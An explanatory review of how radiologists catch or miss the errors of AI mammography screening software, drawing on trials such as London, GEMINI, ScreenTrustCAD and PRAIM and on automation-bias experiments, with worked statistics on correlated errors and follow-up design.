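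The comparison between revealing and concealing the first reader's identity avoids that problem. Revealing it raised the odds of a correct final decision by 42% (interval 14% to 78%). The reported "correction rate" also rose, from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages can't be shares of the first readers' errors, because the second readers corrected nearly half of those errors. The reported test statistic fits 60 and 84 corrections among 440 readings in each group, so the denominator probably includes readings with nothing to correct.

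Second readers dismissed seven of the AI's correct alarms when they were told the first reader was an AI and six when they weren't, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the boxes the AI drew fitted some tumours badly, or that its many false alarms had worn the readers down.

These rates are not reliable forecasts for a working screening programme. Cancer was present in 39% of the women, and readers who keep finding cancer may look harder. The researchers set the AI's threshold for the study to match the human first readers' sensitivity, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. After adjustment to normal cancer prevalence, the results imply recall rates of 20.8% when the AI reads first and 16.8% when a radiologist reads first, both several times the usual European rate.

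The catch rate is also imprecise. If the 52 misses were all separate cancers, the confidence interval around 38% would run from about 26% to 52%, but many were the same cancer shown to several readers, so the real interval is wider. The counts are also inconsistent, because the table has 394 first-reader false alarms, whereas the specificities given for the AI and the radiologists imply about 306. The randomised comparisons are more trustworthy than the absolute rates because both sides of each comparison faced the same artificial conditions. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

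### Why a good reader can have a poor catch rate

A radiologist who finds 80% of all cancers will probably find less than 80% of those the AI missed, because some cancers are hard for anyone to detect. The rate would be 80% if the radiologist and the AI made their errors independently.

Suppose 1,000 women have cancer, and 800 of the tumours are easy to see and 200 are hard. The AI and the radiologist each find 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. Neither influences the other.

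| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the AI | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Of these, found by the radiologist | 72 | 48 | 120 |

The radiologist finds 80% of all the cancers but only 60% of those the AI misses, because most of the AI's misses are hard to detect. As a result, 80 cancers get past both, compared with 40 if their errors were independent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* gives the general rule that when two tests are positively dependent, the second test's sensitivity is lower among people whom the first test cleared.

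Real data show a larger gap. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, ran Transpara on the 122,969 Norwegian examinations mentioned above, which pairs of radiologists had originally read without AI. If a score of 10 counts as a flag, the cancers divide like this:

| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it | Total |
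|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it | 653 | 92 | 745 |
| AI missed it | 99 | 113 | 212 |
| Total | 752 | 205 | 957 |

The radiologists found 79% of all the cancers but only 47% of those the AI missed. Both missed 113 cancers, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. A different AI product showed the same pattern in Norwegian examinations. According to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, the 10% of examinations it scored highest included 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 38% of the interval cancers.

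The phi coefficient (φ) measures how closely two readers' errors go together, and it is 0 when they coincide only as often as chance would predict. If *h* is the human's sensitivity and *a* is the AI's, then among people with cancer:

catch rate = *h* − φ × √( *h*(1 − *h*) × *a*/(1 − *a*) )

In the Norwegian table, φ is 0.41, and the formula gives 0.79 − 0.32 = 0.47. Studies that test each reader separately can estimate *h* and *a* but not φ. People who combine such studies often set φ to zero, which *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls a strong assumption.

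Human and AI errors differ enough to make a second reader worthwhile. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had missed, but not both. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those people missed. A person may also complement an AI better than another AI would. On questions about AI safety, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a φ of 0.41 between three-person panels and an AI model, and 0.60 between two AI models. The match with the Norwegian figure is a coincidence, and nobody has shown that the comparison between models carries over to mammograms.

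Under this formula, the catch rate can fall even though the human reads as well as before. Suppose an update lets the AI in the invented example find all 800 easy cancers but still only 40% of the hard ones. It now misses 120, all of them hard, and the radiologist catches 48. The catch rate has dropped from 60% to 40% because the AI got better. A reader who had started to rely on the AI could produce the same drop, and someone monitoring the check couldn't tell from the final decisions alone which had happened.

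*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit for hospitals that are considering language models, and its method suits screening too. Clinicians record their judgements before seeing the model's answers, and the auditors compare both with the truth. The auditors then repeat the exercise with clinicians using the model. The unaided readings show how many of the model's errors the clinicians could have caught, and the second exercise shows how many they catch when using the model.

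Amoei and colleagues have not yet carried out such an audit, and their calculations suggest that it would have to be large. They propose rejecting a model if it and the clinician are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. An audit in screening would need even more cases because cancer is rare. At the Norwegian miss rate, a programme would have to read about 58,000 mammograms to collect 100 AI misses.

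### The misses nobody has found yet

The day after a screening session, the only known AI misses are the ones a human reader caught, so the measured catch rate is 100% no matter how many the reader missed. The rate falls as cancers that both the AI and the reader missed are diagnosed.

The sensitivities that Kelly and colleagues report show this fall in a single dataset. Their AI found 91.3% of the cancers that the original readers had detected at screening, but only about 25% of the interval cancers and 25% of the next-round cancers.

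| Cancers counted | Missed by the AI | Of these, found by the original readers | Apparent catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 76 | 76 | 100% |
| Plus interval cancers | 328 | 76 | 23% |
| Plus next-round cancers | 919 | 76 | 8% |

All three rows describe the same work by the original readers. The 100% is meaningless, and the 8% is unfair to them because many of the later cancers were too small to see at the time or had not yet formed.

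Radiologists can review the old images and judge which cancers were visible. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed 119 Swiss interval cancers and classed 31% as potentially missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers judged that 17% of 46 interval cancers were clear misses and that another 22% had shown faint but significant signs.

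If 31 to 39% of the 113 Norwegian cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed had been visible, the radiologists' catch rate for visible AI misses would be about 70 to 74%, not 47%. This rough estimate is probably low, because it likely counts too many of the 113 as visible. Cancers that both a person and an AI missed were probably harder to see than the average interval cancer, and reviewers who know that a cancer is there see more than a screening reader would. In a Korean study of 1,097 invasive cancers, covered in RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, the AI missed 14% of the cancers and radiologists had found roughly two-thirds of those, which is close to this range.

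These are all estimates of what people could catch, and most come from radiologists who never saw the AI's output. A reader who knows that the AI has cleared a woman may catch fewer of its errors.

Waiting for cancers to appear doesn't remove every bias, because the readers' own decisions determine who gets tested. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes this problem in a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms. If the AI flagged a woman whom the radiologists had not recalled, nobody investigated the flag. If she had a slow-growing cancer that stayed hidden for more than two years, the study counted the AI's correct alarm as a false one. An evaluation of a human check would then credit the person who dismissed that alarm with removing an error. A false alarm can also be counted as correct, if the AI marks healthy tissue and an unrelated tumour appears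 a year later. Giving every woman an MRI scan and a biopsy would resolve these cases, but the Danish researchers considered this unnecessary and unethical.

A programme in routine use can therefore measure some of the four rates much sooner than others. It can count spoiled clearances within weeks, because recalled women have further tests. It can also estimate fairly early what share of false alarms the readers remove, since nearly all the women whose alarms they dismiss are healthy. The catch rate for misses and the share of correct alarms dismissed depend on cancers that may not be found for years.

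The large field studies provide little evidence on how often radiologists catch AI errors or overrule correct AI alarms. PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD have not reported interval cancer data. MASAI has, but calculating a catch rate would also require matching each interval cancer to its AI score and the radiologist's decision. Warren and colleagues could count the correct alarms that arbitration overruled because they used old mammograms and already knew which women had later developed cancer.

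## When the AI raises an alarm and humans decide whether to act

An AI that replaces the second reader sends more women to arbitration, where arbitrators must decide which of its alarms to act on. Warren and colleagues tested how well arbitrators do this, using mammograms mostly from 2016. The researchers paired the first human reader's original decision with either the original second reader's decision (the human arm) or the Google system's (the AI arm). When a pair's decisions called for arbitration under the centre's rules, two readers reviewed the case together and decided whether to recall the woman.

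Twenty-two readers made 8,732 of these decisions, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Each pair first looked at the current images and any from the previous screening round. They then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the AI's boxes, so they knew whether the second opinion came from the AI. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. The developer trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision and the right answer.

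### What arbitration removed

The table shows how many cancers each pair had flagged before arbitration (at least one of the two recommended recall) and how many remained flagged afterwards. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) |
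| Interval cancers (136) | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that came to light after the original screen, and the human arm had flagged 51. After arbitration, those numbers fell to 31 and 21. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (interval −0.7 to 3.2 percentage points). Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

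Arbitration also removed most of the AI's false alarms. The AI recommended recall for 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the readers overruled it for 2,307 of them (74%). But they also overruled 93 correct alarms. Thirteen of these were for cancers found at the original screen, 28 for interval cancers and 52 for next-round cancers.

The AI had flagged about 332 of the cancers that the programme found without AI at the original screen, and readers in arbitration overruled 4% of those alarms. It had also flagged about 105 of the cancers that the programme had missed and that were found later, and readers overruled 76% of those alarms.

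Accepting every alarm would not have been sensible, because it would have meant recalling another 2,400 women to find at most 93 cancers. That is about 26 recalls per cancer, compared with about five in the AI arm as it stood. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to roughly 9%. To do better, the readers would have had to identify which of the 2,400 women had cancer.

### Why readers dismissed correct alarms

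The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who agreed with it would have recalled a woman who had cancer, but because of a different spot. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and in 20 it had marked the cancer and other places too. In the remaining four, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had marked only one.

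The misplaced boxes may have hurt the AI's credibility, since someone who has just rejected one box has some reason to doubt the next. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without it.

Other studies have found similar problems with the marks AI places on cancers that people miss. Kelly and colleagues report that Google's system put a box on the tumour in only 53% of the next-round cancers it flagged. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined screening in women with previous breast surgery or markers left from an earlier biopsy. The AI gave an intermediate or elevated score to ten mammograms that preceded an interval cancer, but it marked the wrong region in seven.

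Earlier mammograms probably explain many of the other dismissals. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with half of all women sent to arbitration in the AI arm. A spot that looked the same three years ago is usually harmless, but the Google system did not compare new mammograms with earlier ones. Readers said the earlier images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the overruled cases that had them, but they said the same of 60% of cases with earlier images in the AI arm generally.

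Comparison with earlier mammograms can greatly help radiologists recognize false alarms. In the Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) selected 120 mammograms that two AI systems had both scored in their top 5%, although the women remained free of cancer for up to six years. In about 70% of the mammograms, the AI had marked only calcifications. Two radiologists called 93% of them normal when they had earlier images for comparison and 58% when they didn't. The radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, which probably raised both figures but doesn't explain the gap between them.

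Earlier images therefore help people dismiss false alarms, but they could also lead people to dismiss a slow-growing tumour that has barely changed since the last screen. The London data can't show how often that happened.

The software also gave the London readers little information besides the boxes, which didn't indicate whether it had flagged a mass or a calcification. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said the AI was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and 12 said it was unreliable when earlier images existed.

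Calling all 93 decisions wrong is also a little harsh, because some of the tumours found in the next round may have been too small for further tests to find in 2016. The 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer are the most likely to have been real missed opportunities.

### How long people look at an alarm

In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, a panel of two or three people reviewed each woman whom the AI had flagged but routine double reading had cleared. The study recorded how long the panel spent on each case. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports 1,345 such cases among 10,889 women. The panel recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

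The panel settled 848 cases (63%) within 30 seconds and recalled seven of those women. It recalled 19 of the 357 whose review took between 30 seconds and a minute, 19 of the 114 whose review took one to two minutes, and five of the 16 whose review took longer. Nobody recorded the time for the other ten. Even if every review had taken the longest time in its band, the panel would have spent about 18 hours, or less than two hours per additional cancer.

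A 30-second review may still be careful. According to the GEMINI study, reading a whole mammogram takes 59 seconds on average, and here the reviewers had a marked spot to look at. Their most common reason for dismissing an alarm was that nothing had changed since the previous mammogram (54%). In another 30% of cases the marked area looked benign, and in 7% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. People can recognise some of these things very quickly.

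The link between longer reviews and more recalls doesn't show that more time would have found more cancer. A reviewer who sees something odd keeps looking, so suspicion probably causes the long reviews. The three cancers found in under 30 seconds may have been obvious once the AI had pointed to them. The important number is how many of the 841 women whom reviewers dismissed that quickly will turn out to have cancer, but the study doesn't yet have its three-year follow-up.

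Some of the alarms were avoidable. The AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier test on past mammograms from the same site. The vendor had advised recalibrating the AI first, but time limits and governance rules prevented the team from doing so. A stricter preset threshold would have produced fewer alarms and still found 10 of the 11 additional cancers.

Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration during routine reading. People had dismissed a colleague's suspicion, then changed their minds when the AI raised an alarm. People also wrongly overrule human readers. In London, arbitrators dismissed 30 of the 51 later cancers that the human arm had flagged.

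### Do people judge an AI's alarm more harshly than a colleague's?

The consensus meetings in ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study in which two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram, allow a more direct comparison. Karin Dembrower's team published an analysis of these meetings in *Radiology* in 2025. Of the 54,991 women it covered, 5,480 went to a consensus discussion and 1,348 of those were recalled. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the share recalled and the share of recalled women who had cancer. The last column is the product of these two shares.

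| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| The AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The meetings were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. But cancer was more than six times as common among the women recalled after an AI flag. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the difference remained when Dembrower's team counted only invasive cancers, which were found in 13% of the women recalled after an AI flag and 3.07% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag.

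The 22% is based on few cases. The main trial found 19 cancers that only the AI flagged, which would imply about 86 recalls from roughly 1,900 alarms. With those numbers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 32%, and even 15% is far above 3.4%.

The 22% is an average over the women the meetings did recall, so it doesn't show that the meetings should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. To know whether the meetings were too strict, we would need the cancer rate among the women they came closest to recalling.

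The published figures are consistent with the meeting recalling either the right number of women or too few. Suppose the AI alone flags 1,000 women, and the meeting recalls the 46 who look suspicious, ten of whom have cancer. If the other 954 have harmless calcifications and no cancer, then recalling 4.6% and finding cancer in 22% of those recalled is exactly right. But if five of the next 100 most suspicious women have cancer, the meeting should recall those 100 as well, because their 5% yield would be higher than the 3.4% yield it accepts for women flagged by one radiologist.

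Dembrower's team offers two explanations. Radiologists may mistrust the AI, or the mammograms it flags may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. The second explanation would produce a low recall rate even if the meetings treated both sources equally. The Strasbourg results also suggest that mistrust isn't the only cause.

In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the consensus meetings considered an additional 861 women whom only the AI had flagged. The radiologists recalled 149 of them (17%), nearly four times the Stockholm share, and found ten cancers. That is 12 cancers per 1,000 alarms, compared with 10 in Stockholm and 8 in Aberdeen. Recalling a much larger share of the women seems to have found few additional cancers, which suggests that the stricter panels weren't missing many detectable cancers. This is only a hint, because the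 software, thresholds and women differed and the counts are tiny.

### Rare warnings that people act on more often

The warnings in Germany's PRAIM study were much rarer, because the AI issued them only for the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings, or about one for every 117 women in the AI group. They accepted 1,077, meaning they changed their assessment and the case went to a consensus conference. The programme recalled 541 of those women and found 204 cancers.

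| | AI-only alarms or warnings | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI, Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4%) | 11 | 8 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | about 1,900 | about 86 (5%) | 19 | 10 |
| AI as third reader, Germany | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 12 |
| PRAIM, Germany | 2,233 | 541 (24%) | 204 | 91 |

PRAIM's warnings led to a cancer diagnosis about ten times as often as the alarms in Aberdeen or Stockholm, most likely because of the high threshold. The radiologists also spent longer on examinations with a warning, a median of 99 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a warning nor a "normal" tag. But PRAIM didn't compare different thresholds, so it can't show how much of the higher recall rate came from better alarms and how much from radiologists paying more attention to rare ones.

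PRAIM's timing may also have contributed. In the other three studies, the AI raised an alarm about women whom two radiologists had already cleared. In PRAIM, the alarm appeared as soon as one radiologist had cleared a woman, sometimes before the other had read her mammogram. The PRAIM paper says the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". That is probably too strong, because the other radiologist may have flagged some of them independently.

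Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings. The PRAIM researchers say they don't know whether those rejections were correct, and they planned to investigate after two to three years of follow-up. They had not published the results of that follow-up by early December 2026. If 1% of the rejected warnings were for cancers that further tests would have found, the rejections delayed about 12 diagnoses, and if it was 10%, they delayed more than 100, which is over half the number of diagnoses that the warnings led to.

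### Lost early detections or needless recalls avoided?

Most of the dismissals were clearly right. In London, the readers correctly overruled 25 AI alarms for every one they overruled wrongly, and in more than a third of the wrong decisions the AI had marked healthy tissue. None of the four studies supports requiring people to accept whatever the AI flags.

Dismissing an alarm is easier to justify if the cancer would never have harmed the woman. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in the German third-reader study were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Of the 204 cancers found after PRAIM's warnings, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, compared with 19% of all cancers in the study. But the additional cancers in Aberdeen looked more serious. Seven of the 11 were invasive, all grade 2 or 3 on a three-point scale of how abnormal the cells look, and three of the four in situ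 cancers were high-grade. Overdiagnosis may account for some of the cancers the AI finds, but it isn't a good general reason to ignore the AI's alarms.

The London data also show that women whose AI alarms were dismissed had a much higher risk of cancer than women the AI had not flagged, although the AI often couldn't locate the cancer or predict where it would appear. Of the 2,400 AI alarms that arbitration overruled, 80 (about one in 30) were for women who had an interval or next-round cancer. Among unflagged women, the figure was about one in 160.

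If the only options are recall and a three-year wait, that information goes unused. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging as alternatives for certain groups. These might suit women whose AI alarm isn't convincing enough for a recall, but none of the four studies tested them.

The evidence suggests that people mostly filter out false alarms but also lose some early detections. How many they lose is uncertain. The 93 London cases are an upper limit for one system and two centres, and the lower limit depends on how many of those cancers further tests would have found.

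### What follow-up could settle

A programme can begin by linking every dismissed AI alarm to the cancers found at or before the next screen. It should do the same for dismissed alarms from single radiologists, since people would be judging the AI too harshly only if its dismissed alarms were followed by cancer more often than the radiologists' were. It also needs to check whether each cancer arose where the AI had drawn its box, and how large and advanced the cancer was at diagnosis. A woman whose tumour is still small at the next screen has been harmed much less by the delay than one whose tumour has reached her lymph nodes.

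Dembrower's team plans to count interval cancers after dismissed alarms from both the AI and radiologists, and the GEMINI researchers will monitor interval cancers through the screening centre's usual audit. Neither group had published these results by early December 2026. The follow-up may need to be long, since researchers whose work Diagnostic Imaging (2025) covered suggest that some of the AI's apparent false positives might eventually turn out to have been early cancers.

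Follow-up alone can't show what would have happened if the programme had recalled the women. It also can't identify overdiagnosis, because a harmless tumour found at the next screen looks like a cancer that should have been caught earlier.

A randomised trial could measure both the benefit of further imaging after a dismissed AI alarm and the overdiagnosis it causes. A programme would offer immediate imaging to a random half of the women whose AI alarms the arbitrators had dismissed, then follow everyone for at least two more screening rounds. If the imaging found dangerous cancers early, that group would later have fewer interval and advanced cancers, and the total number of cancers in the two groups would gradually become similar. If the total stayed higher in the imaging group, the excess would be overdiagnosis.

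Such a trial would be large but feasible. In London, about 1.2% of the dismissed alarms were for women who went on to have an interval cancer. A trial would need roughly 4,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. At the London alarm rate, that means screening about 150,000 women.

England's EDITH trial, with nearly 700,000 women, could supply enough cases to follow. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial began in November 2026, so the first participants won't be due for another mammogram until late 2029.

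## When the AI misses a cancer and the human has to notice

When the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist has no mark to inspect and may take its absence as a sign that there is nothing to find. Radiologists have used software that marks mammograms since the late 1990s, so this concern is older than modern AI.

### The history of computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searched a mammogram for possible signs of cancer and marked them for the radiologist, who made every decision. One widely used product, ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers but averaged two marks per case. In a British trial, 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without it, and it did not change their average sensitivity or specificity.

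That trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a test set with more of them. Of its 60 mammograms, 30 showed cancer, and ImageChecker had marked only ten of those cancers correctly. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the set with the software's marks. Nineteen other readers later read the same mammograms without the marks.

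| What the software had done | Cancers recalled with the software | Cancers recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

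Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after seeing how badly the first had done, so readers were not randomly assigned. The readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been less inclined to recall anyone. But the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and 9 for correctly marked ones, so a general difference between the groups probably doesn't explain all of the larger gap.

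The readers also had good reason to trust the software. In each 60-case set of the earlier trial, it had left 7 to 13 mammograms unmarked, and only one or two of those showed cancer. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer. Nobody told the readers about the change. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

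Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead a reader. The reader might search an unmarked mammogram less carefully, or might notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because the software hadn't marked it. Readers were supposed to study the films before looking at the marks. That should help with the first problem, but readers could still change their minds once they saw that the software had marked nothing.

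Averages can hide this kind of harm. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial, in which the same people had read every case with and without CAD. With CAD, the detection rate of the 44 less accurate readers rose by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, while that of the six most accurate readers fell by 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones (interval 3.4 to 25.7). The researchers chose these groupings after looking at the data. They also identified the best readers by their unaided scores, which would tend to make those readers look worse on another reading, although the researchers argue that this had little influence.

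Other studies of CAD were more favourable. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read earlier mammograms of women who later had interval cancers, mixed with normal ones. CAD raised their sensitivity from 32% to 42%, but it raised recalls of women without cancer from 17% to 24%. In *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) found that one reader with CAD detected almost as many cancers as two readers without it.

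Results from routine American practice were disappointing. At seven facilities that introduced ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, while the cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but there were only 156 cancers after the change, so the increase could be due to chance.

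By then CAD was spreading quickly, helped by higher payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms by 2008, and puts its cost at over $400 million a year. The researchers compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way.

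Among the 107 radiologists who had read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. CAD may have made them miss cancers they would otherwise have found, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. The readings without CAD probably included only about 230 cancers, and some radiologists used CAD at one site but not at another, so differences between the sites could have contributed.

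Lehman and colleagues also explain why CAD's marks helped so little. Even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Modern AI raises far fewer false alarms, so its marks deserve more attention, but it also leaves many more mammograms unmarked. ImageChecker left only 23 to 41% of the normal mammograms in the British trial unmarked, whereas the Google system in London left about 93% unmarked. A radiologist can't take extra care with every one of those.

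### Giving radiologists wrong advice on purpose

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides follow-up. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

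| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the five very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years' experience on average, still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the group had only five people.

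The experiment is weaker evidence about missed cancers than its dramatic figures suggest. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the 12 may have been difficult anyway. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a wrong recall decision. Experience made the clearest difference when the suggested category was too high, which in screening would be a false alarm.

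According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a team led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan had six radiologists read 200 mammograms, first without AI and then with it at least a month later. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of altered cases when they saw it before making their own decision, and in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards.

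The second figure is more surprising because those radiologists had already made a correct decision and then abandoned it. It supports the idea that AI can change how people interpret what they have seen, as well as how carefully they look. Pesapane's team presents the results as a demonstration that radiologists are vulnerable to this, not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening.

### Tracking where radiologists look

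Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested readers on real AI misses while a camera tracked their eyes. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a Lunit product. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

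For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader went from finding ten of them to five or six. But the readers did better with AI on the 14 women it had wrongly marked. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning they recalled fewer of these women.

This second result makes it less clear that the AI caused the first. Every reader did the unaided round first, so something other than the AI could have made them less willing to recall women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The eye tracking suggests otherwise. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' search changed only in cases where the AI was wrong.

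The scores next to the AI's marks may also have reassured the readers. The software showed any mark that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many marks may have looked like weak suspicions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows the mammogram of a healthy woman in whom six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. When the readers saw the AI's three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, only two marked something suspicious.

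When the AI missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Taib and colleagues interpret this as readers putting less effort into searching. But the difference is about one fixation every half a minute, which seems too small to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. Many readers probably looked at much the same tissue and judged it differently, although a small average change could hide a large one in the few places that mattered.

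Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, also tracked radiologists' eyes and found that AI helped. Twelve radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without Transpara. Sensitivity was 87.2% with AI and 81.7% without it, and specificity was 91.1% and 89.0%. Either difference could be due to chance, but overall accuracy clearly improved. It was measured by the area under the curve, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than one without it, which rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI.

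With AI, the radiologists spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4) and looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%). Their total reading time hardly changed. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true if the AI has marked the right place. But if the cancer is somewhere else, the radiologist is less likely to look at it. The study's averages combine cancers the AI marked with any it missed, so they can improve even if readers get worse at finding the missed ones.

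Both experiments are therefore compatible with the same change in behaviour. Taib and colleagues chose cases so that the AI missed 35% of the cancers, which reveals the harm of relying on it.

### What German radiologists did with examinations tagged normal

Germany's PRAIM study provides field data on this problem, because radiologists still read the examinations that its software tagged as normal. Any cancer they found in one of these was an AI miss that people had caught. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* gives these counts, without the statistical weighting used for the study's main results:

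| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (52 per 1,000) | 5,454 (51 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
| Women who had a biopsy | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

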